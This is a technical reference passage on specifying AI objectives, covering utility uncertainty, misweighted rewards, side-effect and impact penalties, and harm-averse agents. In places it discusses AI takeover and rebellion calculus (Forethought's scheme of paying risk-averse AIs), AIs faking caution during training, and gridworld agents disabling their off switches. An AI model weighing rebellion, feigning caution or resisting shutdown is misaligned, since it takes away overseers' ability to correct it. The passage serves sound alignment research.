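Consider a robot that can stand on a left, middle or right square and is uncertain which of two objectives is correct. The first gives it 1 for each turn on the left square, and the second gives it 1 for each turn on the right. The robot assigns them probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%. Its best plan is to go left and stay there, which has an expected score of 0.501 per turn. Dividing its time between left and right has an expected score slightly below 0.5, because the robot spends some turns crossing the middle. Someone who held the second objective, but did not yet know which one the robot would find more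 likely, would agree to the rule of maximizing the expected score, even though the result seems unfair to the second objective. The rule offers about an even chance of the full score, instead of a certainty of slightly less than half of it.

The argument relies on the two candidates being equally easy to satisfy. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that its goal is for people to flourish and 10% sure that its goal is a high number in a database of how people are doing. With all its resources, it could score 1 on the first or 100 on the second. Weighted by probability, these scores are 0.9 and 10, so it devotes everything to the database. Adding a constant to either candidate still wouldn't change the agent's choice, but multiplying only one of them by a constant could. (The figures here and in the next paragraph are this reference's own.)

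Normalisation, which rescales every candidate to a common range, removes this advantage, but each method of normalising adds some distortion. In the earlier four-outcome example, utilities run from −100 to 100, so the gap of 90 between today's world and flourishing takes up 45% of the range. If mass suffering were at −10,000, the same gap would take up less than 1%. After both versions were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the one that assigns mass suffering the lower utility would have much less influence over ordinary choices.

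Diminishing returns also change the robot's best plan. Suppose the robot's reward for another turn on a square is 1/(1 + log n), where n is the number of turns it has already spent there. After 1,000 turns on the left, another one is worth about 0.13. Even if the robot were 80% confident in the left-hand objective, a fresh turn on the right would have a higher expected value. As long as both candidates have some chance of being correct and the robot discounts later rewards at all, its best plan is to keep returning to both squares forever.

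Much of the fear of extreme optimisation seems to come from the fact that human values are not linear. People don't think a universe with twice the friendship and no fun is as good as one with both, and they see a universe without people as a failure, not just as the zero point on a linear scale. An agent that models their values as linear will make trades they would hate. Designers could include diminishing returns in the candidate objectives, but they would have to estimate how quickly returns diminish, and an error in that estimate would lead to a milder form of the same problem.

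None of this helps if the correct objective isn't among the candidates. A learning system that favors simple explanations may give human values a tiny probability because they are complicated, or omit them entirely. If the agent can find out more about what people want, it should usually do that before committing to any mixture.

### Objectives with inaccurate weights

An objective can include everything people value and still have the wrong weights. A model of a household's shopping shows how much this costs. An agent has a fixed budget to spend on k goods, and the household's utility is

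u = c₁ log x₁ + c₂ log x₂ + … + cₖ log xₖ

where xⱼ is the amount of good j and cⱼ is its weight. The best plan divides the budget in proportion to the weights. The agent has only estimates, ĉⱼ, and divides the budget in proportion to those. If C is the sum of the true weights and Ĉ the sum of the estimates, the household's loss compared with the best plan is

L = Σ cⱼ log[(cⱼ/C)/(ĉⱼ/Ĉ)]

The loss is C times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and estimated shares. Multiplying every estimate by the same number does not change the shares, so it adds no loss. As an estimate approaches zero, the loss grows without limit, because the household ends up with almost none of a good it needs.

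Overweighting a good can cause a larger loss than underweighting it by the same factor. Suppose ten goods each have a true weight of 1. By this reference's own calculation, an agent that underweights one of them by a factor of 100 causes a loss of 3.6. An agent that overweights one by a factor of 100 causes a loss of 19.3, because it spends most of the money on that good and too little on the other nine. Designers who multiply a single penalty by a large factor to be safe run a similar risk.

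The model also gives an average loss when the errors are random. Suppose the logarithms of the true weights vary normally around 0 with standard deviation η, and the logarithms of the ratios ĉⱼ/cⱼ do the same with standard deviation σ. For many goods and moderate errors, the expected loss is approximately

E(L) ≈ k × (σ²/2) × e^(η²/2)

The loss grows with the square of σ, so halving the typical error on this scale removes three quarters of the loss. The loss is easier to interpret as an equivalent cut in the household's budget. With σ = 1, a typical estimate is wrong by a factor of about 2.7, and the loss is equivalent to a 39% cut. With σ = 2, the equivalent cut is 86%.

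The agent should still use its estimates despite these losses. In simulations that ranked 1,000 spending plans by estimated utility, true utility rose with rank all the way to the top when σ was 1. When σ was 3, true utility rose until about the 950th plan and then dropped sharply, so an agent would have done better to choose a plan at the 95th percentile than the one it ranked highest. An agent that knew how unreliable its estimates were, and corrected for it, should not have this problem.

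In a related simulation, an agent inferred a utility function from noisy rankings of 20 example states. The agent's favourite among 1,000 new states was in the worst fifth about a quarter of the time, slightly more often than a random choice would be. With only 100 runs, that difference could easily be due to chance, but the inferred function gave the agent little protection against choosing a terrible state.

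### The level from which a loss is measured

The household's loss is relative to the best possible plan, so any error in the weights counts as a loss, even if the household is much better off than before the agent went shopping. By definition, pursuing an imperfect objective achieves less than pursuing the true one. People often confuse this with the claim that pursuing the imperfect objective far enough makes things worse than they were at the start, which may be false.

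For every true objective V that ends up lower than an imperfect objective U, there is another that ends up higher. Let V′ = 2U − V. If U goes from 10 to 30 while V falls from 10 to 5, V′ rises from 10 to 55. An agent that pursued U would leave people who valued V worse off and do better than expected for people who valued V′. More natural objectives can also be misspecified without disastrous results. For example, someone who wants the highest total welfare might give an agent the more cautious goal of helping whoever is worst off. The agent would then be less efficient at increasing total welfare than it could have been.

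The danger therefore depends on particular features of human values, such as diminishing returns, as well as on the objective's imperfection. It also depends on where zero is set. Suppose the robot on the squares could reach a new square worth 1.5 under the first candidate objective and −0.1 under the second. It would go there, since the weighted average is about 0.7. Calling this move harmful under the second objective assumes that zero is what would happen if nobody tried to raise or lower either score. With a lower zero, the same square would be a large gain under the first objective and a small gain under the second.

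### How much an objective has to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, define a catastrophe using two reference values. The "contemporary value" is the best expected result from an agent that knows nothing about its environment or its designers' wishes. Such an agent will mostly flail about, like a robot with an untrained network that falls over and lies there, so the result is useless but harmless. The "primordial value" is the best expected result from an agent that understands its environment perfectly and pursues an arbitrary goal. This agent will rearrange the world to suit its goal, so the researchers expect the primordial value to be much lower. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two values.

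Their main theorem gives the least information about the designers' wishes that an objective must contain to avoid catastrophe:

information ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ v)

V† is the threshold for catastrophe, and v is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the result. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V† and v. Each outcome has a highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might be in, and p is the largest of these averages. If p is small, any single good outcome will probably be unavailable, so the designers need to describe a long list of alternatives.

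Suppose V† is 0.5, v is 0.001 and p is one in a billion (this reference's own figures). D is then about 4 bits, and the objective must contain at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot of human judgement, but people have assembled larger data sets. Marklund and colleagues reach a far larger figure for an agent that writes software, because describing one outcome of its work might take terabytes and a sufficient list might contain millions or billions of outcomes. Their conclusion that a safe objective needs a prohibitive amount of information therefore depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

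The theorem also depends on the strong assumption that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about a nearly identical one. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes come in groups of equal value. They argue that grouping helps little if similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. Human judgements about one outcome do carry over to similar ones, so the theorem probably overstates how much designers have to specify.

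The strength of the theorem's guarantee depends on the zero point of the rewards. The designers' rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the primordial value must be at least zero. If we add 0.1 to every reward, assuming none then exceeds 1, the agent behaves as before. But V† becomes 0.6, v becomes 0.101, and D drops from about 4 bits to about 1.1. The formula now gives a weaker guarantee of the problem's difficulty, though the problem is no easier.

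Marklund and colleagues note that an agent maximising the exact negative of the designers' reward would typically cause far worse outcomes than one with an arbitrary goal. The catastrophes in their theorem are of the latter, milder kind, which fits Yudkowsky's view of most simple goals.

They also prove that an objective with very little information can still be useful if designers limit how hard the agent pursues it. The agent maximises

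λ × (expected reward under the imperfect objective) − (divergence from harmless behaviour)

Some combination of λ and objective gives a better result than the contemporary value, provided that the best uninformed policies aren't all equally good in practice. The expression has the same form as the reward for GPT-2, with λ as the inverse of the penalty weight β, so the scale of the objective matters here too. The theorem shows only that a suitable λ exists, and designers would have to find it without knowing the true reward. They could waste the agent's abilities by setting λ too low or bring back the original problem by setting it too high.

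### Rewarding the means as well as the end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies one way an objective can be wrong. People often approve of something because of what it will lead to. A system that learns from their choices may infer that they value it for itself, and reward the agent for it.

The researchers measure this error by mixing the true reward r with the long-run value V*, which is the future reward that a state leads to under the best policy, compared with the average. A learned reward r̂ confuses the two to degree β if

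c r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV*

for some positive c and some constant k. (This β has nothing to do with the penalty weight.) The two constants are there so that shifting or stretching r̂ leaves the degree of confusion unchanged. This is appropriate because the tasks they consider never end.

Marklund and colleagues give an example with three states. In the common state, the reward is 0 and the agent usually has to wait a long time before it can leave. It then passes through an intermediate state, where the reward is −1, to a goal state, where the reward is a large number M, and returns to the common state. The agent can also stay in the intermediate state forever, which is the worst policy, with an average reward of −1. They prove that for any fixed minimum degree of confusion, however small, an agent that maximises r̂ will stay there forever if M is large enough and the wait is long enough.

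To illustrate why with our own numbers, suppose M is 100 and the average wait is 100 steps. A full cycle then takes 102 steps and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Because the intermediate state leads straight to the goal, its long-run value is about 97 higher than that of the common state. With 5% confusion (β = 5%), the learned reward for the intermediate state is about 3.9 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, staying there earns about 3.9 per step, while the full cycle earns about 1.0. Staying becomes the best policy under the learned reward once β exceeds roughly 2%.

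Asymmetric scaling doesn't fix this, because the learned reward for the intermediate state is already positive and multiplying negative rewards by ten doesn't change it. If designers first moved zero up to 4, the intermediate state would become slightly negative, but so would the common state, where the agent spends most of the cycle. Multiplying the negative rewards would then make leaving even less attractive.

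The potential-based additions described earlier avoid the problem, because an agent gains nothing more from them by staying in the intermediate state. Common methods of learning a reward from human choices do not guarantee this. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single steps by where they lead, but the system assumes they are judging only the immediate reward, the system will learn the long-run value, up to a constant, instead of the immediate reward. In the three-state example, this leads to the worst policy for any M slightly above 1 if the wait is long.

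An earlier experiment with Atari games shows something similar. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent had to climb a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns to reward short periods of resisting a compulsion. Since a cured patient would stop coming, the therapist might keep arranging short periods and never move on to longer ones.

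The proof of severe misalignment covers only the three-state example, and the researchers say their exact definition of confusion is probably too strict for real systems. They expect trouble wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some promising but unrewarding state is easy to occupy. Many tasks that end once they succeed meet these conditions.

### Agents that care less about each additional resource

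The curvature of an agent's utility function matters more when the agent is unsure of success. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems so that each additional unit of money or computing power is worth less to them than the last. Such a system might prefer a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. If its goals turned out to be wrong, people could pay it to cooperate, and it would prefer a likely payment to a risky rebellion.

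Suppose an AI wants to make paperclips and believes it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, with nothing if it fails. If its utility is linear in resources, it will cooperate only if offered more than half the universe. If its utility is the square root of its resources, it will accept anything over a quarter, since √0.25 = 0.5. The square root example and the table below are this reference's own illustrations. The table shows the smallest offer the AI would accept if it were certain to receive it, and the last column uses the curve that Forethought recommends.

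| What the AI owns whatever happens | Straight line | Square root | Logarithm | Forethought's curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 of a universe | 0.25 | Any amount | $69 |
| One further universe's worth | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.41 | $69 |
| Ten further universes' worth | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 | $69 |

How much protection a square-root or logarithmic utility function gives depends on which level of resources counts as zero. Both curves are steepest near zero and flatten as resources grow, so an AI that already owns a lot behaves almost as if its utility were linear in resources. The starting level may be hard to control, because an AI might count resources belonging to other copies of itself as its own.

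Forethought avoids this by recommending constant absolute risk aversion, with the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is wealth in dollars and α sets the degree of caution. Adding existing wealth w₀ multiplies the exponential term by the constant e^(−αw₀). That is a positive affine transformation, so the AI makes the same choices however rich it is. The curve also has an upper limit of 1, so even the whole universe is worth only slightly more to the AI than a few hundred dollars when α is 0.01.

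In Forethought's main example, the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay it as promised and a 50% chance that a rebellion would succeed. An offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate, which Forethought translates into about 10 cents a day. If α is ten thousand times smaller, the offer rises to $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which might still be affordable for a very capable system. But if the AI thinks rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay, no offer is enough, because the upper limit on utility applies to payments too. The scheme is therefore meant for systems that are not yet confident of winning. Setting α much higher creates a different problem, because the AI might then prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of earning $394 honestly.

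#### What the curve does to bad outcomes

The recommended curve is nearly flat at high values and extremely steep at low ones. This is harmless if wealth can't fall below zero. But an AI may care about resources only as a means to something else, and its attitude to risk would then extend to the state of the world. Forethought describes an AI that wants blue paperclips and dislikes red ones. With α at 0.01, it would give up a near certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones.

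An AI that cared about human welfare in this way could be dangerous even with the correct sign. Forethought suggests that it might try to drive humanity extinct to prevent a tiny risk of something worse. In the four-outcome example, bending the original utilities with the same formula and α = 0.1 makes today's world worth about 0.63, an empty world 0 and mass suffering about −22,000. The agent would then prefer to empty the world if the chance of today's world turning into mass suffering exceeded about 1 in 35,000. Under the original utilities, that chance would have to exceed 9%.

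If the sign of the whole utility function is reversed, the bend increases the danger. Under the original utilities, the reversed agent that could either empty the world or attempt to cause mass suffering would make the attempt only if its chance of success was above 50%. Under the bent utilities, it loses about 1 point if the attempt fails and leads to flourishing, and gains about 22,000 if it succeeds, so it would try even with a chance of about 1 in 22,000.

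Forethought advises companies against combining this kind of risk aversion with unrestricted pursuit of welfare, though it does not discuss reversed signs. It recommends goals such as following instructions within fixed limits, so that the AI would regard serious disobedience as a catastrophe. Payment can also persuade a cautious AI to accept some risk, since the AI can use the money to soften a catastrophe. If the AI is more than 50% confident that it could spend its payment in a catastrophe, it will follow instructions that roughly double the risk of one. It would need to be 99.9% confident to follow an instruction that multiplied a small risk by 1,000.

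#### Other objections

A cautious AI might see takeover as a form of insurance. Forethought considers a case in which an AI faces a 20% risk of a catastrophe that only a successful rebellion would prevent. Rebelling would halve the risk to 10%. Cooperating would leave it at 20%, but the AI would have a 51% chance of being paid, and the money would soften the catastrophe. The chance of an unsoftened catastrophe would then be 9.8%, slightly lower than if it rebelled, so the AI would cooperate. The argument is valid for these numbers, but the margin is narrow, and it works only if a few hundred dollars' worth of paperclips makes a real difference to how the AI regards a catastrophe.

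Someone else might also try to buy the AI's loyalty. But because the AI's utility has an upper limit, a rival it trusts less can't make up for the difference in trust with a larger offer. Forethought also argues that an intelligent system would have no obvious reason to abandon preferences under which the universe is barely better than $394, since they satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and nobody could exploit them through a series of bad trades.

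The greatest uncertainty is whether training would produce the curve. Developers can offer an AI real gambles for small sums, but they can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. Forethought proposes training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes up to $100,000. It reports early experiments in which caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to hypothetical choices with astronomical stakes. An AI that already had ambitious goals and understood its situation could also imitate caution throughout training. Forethought responds that risk aversion is a simple trait and may be quick to learn, so developers might instil it before a system is capable of this deception.

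## Simulated agents with loss-averse rewards or side-effect penalties

Researchers can test such curves directly by giving a small simulated agent an objective, letting it learn, and measuring the damage. Most of these experiments use gridworlds, which are simple maps where the agent moves one square at a time. The researchers measure what they really want with a separate score that the agent never sees.

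### Punishing losses more than rewarding gains

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, gave their agents two objectives. The performance objective rewarded finishing a task, and the alignment objective penalised damage along the way. For each action, the agent estimated the total reward it could expect on each objective. It then passed each estimate, x, through a curve and added the results. Three of the curves were:

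- ELA (exponential loss aversion): 1 − e^(−x)
- SFELLA (split-function exp-log loss aversion): ln(1 + x) above zero, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise
- SEBA (squared error based alignment): x for performance, and −x² for alignment, which is never above zero

Under SFELLA, a loss of 3 counts as about −19 and a gain of 3 as about 1.4. ELA treats losses the same way, but its value can never exceed 1, so an agent that already expects a gain of 3 has almost no incentive to seek more. SFELLA uses a logarithm for gains, so large gains remain worth pursuing.

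In the rival method, which earlier researchers developed for the same tasks, the agent first tries to raise the alignment objective to a set threshold, and only then maximises performance. Smith and colleagues also tested a plain sum of the two objectives.

In BreakableBottles, the agent delivers bottles along a corridor and sometimes drops one, which breaks. In UnbreakableBottles, it can pick the dropped bottle up again. In Doors, it can walk around the doors in 10 moves, go straight through them in 6, or go through and close them behind it in 8. In Sokoban, a box blocks the way, and taking the quickest route pushes it permanently into a corner. The hidden score subtracts 50 for each bottle left on the way, 10 for leaving a door open, and 25 for each wall the box ends up touching.

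After 5,000 practice runs, the best new function and the threshold method performed almost equally well. The table therefore gives the average hidden score during training, which reflects the mistakes an agent makes while it learns.

| Task | Plain sum | SEBA | SFELLA | Threshold | Plain sum, penalty × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 1.48 | 1.43 | 6.54 | 1.81 | 6.05 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 28.76 | 28.71 | 27.99 | 27.09 | 27.42 |
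| Doors | −0.47 | −0.48 | 4.38 | 3.87 | 3.95 |
| Sokoban | −14.97 | −14.98 | −10.29 | 10.76 | 10.86 |

SFELLA did much better than the threshold method in BreakableBottles and slightly better in two other tasks. It failed badly in Sokoban, where its score suggests that it usually pushed the box into the corner. SEBA did no better than the plain sum, probably because squaring a penalty of about 1 leaves it at about 1.

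For the last column, Smith and colleagues multiplied the alignment penalty by 100. With that weight, a plain sum with no curve did at least as well as the threshold method in every task. It scored far higher than SFELLA in Sokoban and slightly lower in the other tasks. Much of the benefit of a loss-averse curve therefore seems to come from giving damage more weight, which an ordinary multiplier can also do. But the multiplier has to be large enough, since the plain sum still scored −14.95 in Sokoban when the penalty was multiplied by 10.

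SFELLA also needs the right scale. Multiplying the performance rewards by anything from 0.01 to 100 kept its BreakableBottles score between 5.5 and 6.5, because the logarithm flattens large gains. It was much more sensitive to the size of the penalty. Multiplying the penalty by 10 raised its Sokoban score from −10.29 to 10.92, the best result in that task, while multiplying it by 100 lowered its BreakableBottles score to −3.49. The range of penalty scales that work well is so narrow because the exponential turns a penalty of 1 into about 1.7 and a penalty of 10 into about 22,000.

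The results were worse when Smith and colleagues applied the curve to each separate reward instead of to the expected total. SFELLA lost its lead in BreakableBottles and fell far behind the threshold method in Doors. The researchers attribute the change to differences in how fast the agent learns from gains and losses, but there may be a simpler reason. Suppose, using this reference's own figures, that reaching the goal adds 50, each move subtracts 1 and an open door subtracts 1. Closing the doors takes two extra moves, which lowers the performance total from 44 to 42. After the logarithm, that is a loss of 0.05, well below SFELLA's penalty of 1.7 for the open door. If the curve applies to each move separately, the two extra moves subtract 1.7 each, and the agent does better by leaving the door open.

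### How moving zero changes the choice

SFELLA treats gains and losses differently, so its choices depend on where the zero point is. In an example made up for this report, an agent compares two plans by their scores on two objectives.

| | Plan A | Plan B | SFELLA picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 3 and −1 | 0 and 0 | |
| SFELLA total | 1.39 − 1.72 = −0.33 | 0 | B |
| Add 2 to every score | 5 and 1 | 2 and 2 | |
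| SFELLA total | 1.79 + 0.69 = 2.48 | 1.10 + 1.10 = 2.20 | A |

An agent that simply added up the scores would pick A both times. With SFELLA, the shift turns A's loss into a small gain, and the agent stops treating it as something to avoid.

ELA picks B both times. Its curve has the same shape as Forethought's curve for wealth, so adding 2 to every score shrinks the gap between the plans from 0.77 to 0.10 but leaves B ahead. However, ELA's choice can depend on the zero point if the objectives shift by different amounts. Adding 2 to the second score alone cuts that objective's weight to about a seventh, and ELA then picks A. SEBA largely avoids this problem because it is linear in performance and its alignment objective has a natural zero, the point where there are no violations.

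Smith and colleagues give taking no action a score of 0 and want the curve to preserve the sign of every score, so that an agent can tell whether an action is better than doing nothing. This makes sense when doing nothing is harmless, but if a firefighting robot does nothing, the house burns down. With that outcome as zero, every room the robot saves is a gain, and SFELLA gives each further room less weight. SFELLA would instead treat burned rooms as losses, and give each further one more weight, if the undamaged house were zero.

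None of these experiments reversed a sign, but we can work out what would happen. Suppose an agent with a reversed reward can choose between scoring −5 on each of two objectives and scoring −10 on one and 0 on the other. With a plain sum, it would be indifferent. With SFELLA, it would value the first outcome at about 295 and the second at about 22,000. As with Forethought's curve, the curvature makes a sign error worse, here because the agent would prefer the most severe loss it can cause on a single objective.

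### Penalties for changing the world

A loss-averse curve can only penalise damage that the objective already includes. Designers who can't list everything that might go wrong could instead penalise the AI for having a large effect of any kind. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed a utility function of the form

U = u − μR

Here u measures success at the task, R measures the AI's impact on the world, and μ sets how much the impact counts.

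The method requires u to have an upper limit, because no finite penalty weight μ can reliably restrain an AI with an unbounded goal. In this reference's own example, u can't rise above 1, and doing nothing gives a u of 0 and an impact R of 0. The AI will then refuse every plan with an impact above 1/μ. The limit should also be easy to reach, so that the AI can get nearly all the available reward from a modest plan.

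To measure impact, designers need a comparison state. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. To make that world a real possibility, designers could send the signal that starts the AI through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then compares the future it expects with the future it would expect if the gas had blocked the signal.

Every action moves countless atoms, so the measure has to ignore trivial differences. One proposal is to choose millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest change that the AI makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. The measure uses probabilities because even a trivial act can have large effects that nobody could foresee. If an AI serves apricots for breakfast and this happens to sway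 an unpredictable voter who decides a close election, the AI's expected impact is still low.

The design is very vulnerable to a sign error that reverses only the penalty, so that the AI maximises u + μR. A working AI is safe because u is limited and μR can outweigh it, but for the same reason an AI with a reversed penalty would mostly try to change the world as much as possible. This could easily kill everyone, although the reversed penalty doesn't specifically reward suffering. Reducing μ would weaken this effect, but it would also let a working AI have a larger impact.

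### Choosing the comparison state

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested how simulated agents behave when the comparison state changes. At each step, they subtracted a penalty βd from the agent's reward, where d measures how far the current state departs from the comparison state. A penalty is more flexible than a ban on irreversible actions, which would prevent the agent from making an omelette. With a penalty, the agent can break eggs when the reward is large enough, but is still discouraged from breaking a vase to save a few steps.

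Their preferred measure is relative reachability. For every possible state of the world, it asks how much harder that state is to reach from the current state, s, than from the comparison state, c. It then takes the average:

d = average over all states x of max(reach(c, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

An earlier measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the comparison state. Once an agent had done anything irreversible, it received the maximum penalty, so the penalty was the same for breaking one vase or a hundred.

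The experiments tested three comparison states: the agent's starting state, the state that would exist if the agent had never acted (inaction), and the state that would exist if it had skipped only its latest action (stepwise inaction). The choice of comparison state can change how the agent behaves.

In one task, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. An agent that compares the world with its starting state takes the dish off the belt, because eating is irreversible and counts as a side effect. In another task, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt. If it compares the world with one in which it never acted, the intact vase counts as a side effect, because the vase would otherwise have broken. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break.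 In the third task, the agent can push a box into a corner or, by a slightly longer route, to the side.

The table shows results for the version of relative reachability that treats a state as less reachable the longer it takes to reach. A score of 1 is the best possible, and 0 means the agent consistently behaved badly.

| Comparison state | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0 |
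| Starting state | 0 | Good | Near 1 |
| Inaction | Near 1 | 0 | Near 1 |
| Stepwise inaction | Near 1 | Good | Near 1 |

The penalty helped in the box task, where an agent without one always did damage. In the other two tasks, a penalty with the wrong comparison state was much worse than no penalty. The comparison state works like a zero point, because the agent is penalized for departing from it and can reduce the penalty by returning to it. Unlike the zero point of an ordinary utility function, it can completely change what the agent does.

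For every combination of task and penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one with the highest hidden score, so these results are a best case for the choice of β. Designers who need a side-effect penalty in the real world usually can't measure the hidden score, so they couldn't choose β this way.

Stepwise inaction did best overall, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that it can miss delayed effects. When an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, it isn't penalized because the vase hasn't broken yet. When the vase later breaks, the agent still isn't penalized, because the comparison state also contains the broken vase. To catch such effects, the agent has to predict what would happen if it took each action and then did nothing.

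The second weakness is that doing nothing can be disastrous. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent is driving along a winding road with coffee in the car. If it stopped steering, the car would crash and spill the coffee anyway, so spilling it doesn't count as a side effect when compared with doing nothing. A better comparison would be an agent that keeps following the road, but someone has to define the equivalent for every task.

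### Penalising losses or any change

Relative reachability is one-sided, since it penalises an agent only for making states harder to reach. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) argues for a two-sided penalty, which also applies when the agent gains options, because people must remain able to correct the agent. If an agent would shut down by default, resisting the shutdown increases what it can achieve, so a one-sided penalty does not apply.

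The tests by Krakovna and colleagues support this. When the penalty was based on a comparison with a world in which the agent never acted, agents with one-sided penalties disabled their off switch to reach the goal, but agents with two-sided penalties did not. When the comparison was with the starting state, neither kind of agent disabled the switch, probably because doing so was irreversible. But a two-sided penalty also discourages improvements that people would welcome. It was the more harmful version in the vase task when the comparison was with inaction, because it penalized taking the vase off the belt even when the agent could easily reverse that step.

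Turner and colleagues call their method attainable utility preservation. Besides its task, the agent receives a set of auxiliary goals, and the penalty is the total change in how well it could achieve them:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

Here Qᵢ is the total reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i after taking the action. The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what people want. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one. In the experiments, five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects.

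The simplest version still failed the off-switch test because of delayed effects. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent is running. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.996, running forever is worth 250. But if the agent can wait another step before disabling the switch, it loses only 1 of those 250 points by waiting. The penalty for disabling the switch now is therefore 1, when it should be about 250. Comparing the long-term results of acting once with those of never acting restores the larger penalty.

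### Setting the size of the penalty

Auxiliary rewards can be on any scale, and doubling them all would double the penalty. To prevent this, Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the total that the agent could achieve by doing nothing:

R′ = R − λ × penalty / Σ Qᵢ(doing nothing)

R is the reward for the task and λ is the weight on the penalty. Normalising the penalty removes the effect of scale, but makes the penalty depend on the zero point of the auxiliary rewards. In an example constructed for this reference, an agent has one auxiliary goal, worth 10 if it does nothing and 8 after some action. The normalised penalty is 2/10, or 0.2. Multiplying the auxiliary rewards by 5 gives 10/50, which is still 0.2. But adding 1 to the auxiliary reward at every step, with a discount factor of 0.99, raises both totals by 100. The penalty falls to 2/110, or about 0.02, although the action has the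 same effect.

Turner and colleagues mention a second option, dividing by the penalty for some mild action. This avoids the problem in tasks that never end, because a constant then cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction. Designers would have to choose a mild action that still has some measurable effect.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts the penalty's weight while the agent is running. It replaces the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be language models, that score each proposed action. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for the action and their scores for a safe alternative, such as doing nothing. Adding a constant to all of an overseer's scores doesn't change the penalty, because the constant cancels.

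They drop the normalisation and let λ adjust to the scale of the scores. After each action, the system updates it by

new λ = old λ + η(loss − α)

The loss runs from 0 for a harmless action to 1 for a full violation, α is the violation rate the designers will tolerate, and η sets the speed of adjustment. If every overseer's scores doubled, λ would tend to settle at about half its former value. But an overseer that scores on a larger scale than the others would still dominate the penalty.

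Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of violations will not exceed α, whatever situations the agent meets, as long as the safe alternative is safe and differs from every other action in at least one overseer's score. They tested the method on text adventure games with moral choices, where a stronger language model chose actions and five weaker ones scored them. In one game, the model's violation rate without a penalty was 21.5%, and its average reward was 54. With a target of 10%, the violation rate fell to 10.9% and the average reward to 49. Always taking the safest option eliminated violations but earned only 35. In a separate test on software engineering, weaker models also kept the rate of deliberately planted security flaws close to the target.

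These results suggest that designers don't have to guess the right weight in advance, at least for frequent and observable harms. But the method makes an agent more cautious only after a violation. With η at 0.1 and α at 0.05, a full violation raises λ by 0.095 and each safe action lowers it by 0.005, so 19 safe actions cancel the effect of one violation. An agent that does no harm therefore becomes steadily less cautious until it does some. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

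The basic update rule also risks a sign error, because λ can fall below zero during a long safe period, and a negative λ rewards the agent for departing from the safe option. In the software test, a lower bound of zero on λ prevented this.

### Harm compared with what would have happened

A side-effect penalty makes no distinction between good and bad changes, except where it counts only lost options. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure how much worse off an action leaves a person than a default action would have. If the default would have given the person utility U₀ and the actual result is U, then

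harm = max(0, U₀ − U)

The agent maximises the expected value of U − λ × harm. Harm is how much worse off a person ends up than they would have been under the default action, and benefit is how much better off. Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. An agent with a positive λ therefore gives losses more weight than gains, as in ordinary asymmetric scaling, but it measures both against what would have happened to that person under the default.

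In one example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. An agent that only counts survivors is indifferent between the two, but doctors favour the first. Half of the patients the second treatment kills would have survived untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1, while the first treatment's is 0. An agent that penalises expected harm with any positive weight λ therefore chooses the first.

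Ordinary risk aversion can't make this distinction, since both treatments leave the same share of patients alive. Richens and colleagues show that it can also lead an agent to harm someone. In their example, Alice has invested $80, with an average return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return her $80. An assistant that maximises the average return minus λ times its variance never makes the trade. With λ at 0.004, for instance, the trade scores 110 − 0.004 × 10,000 = 70, so the assistant cancels for a score of 80. The trade would have left Alice $10 better off than keeping the investment unchanged, whatever the market did. A harm-averse assistant counts no harm from the trade, because any loss Alice suffers would have happened without it.

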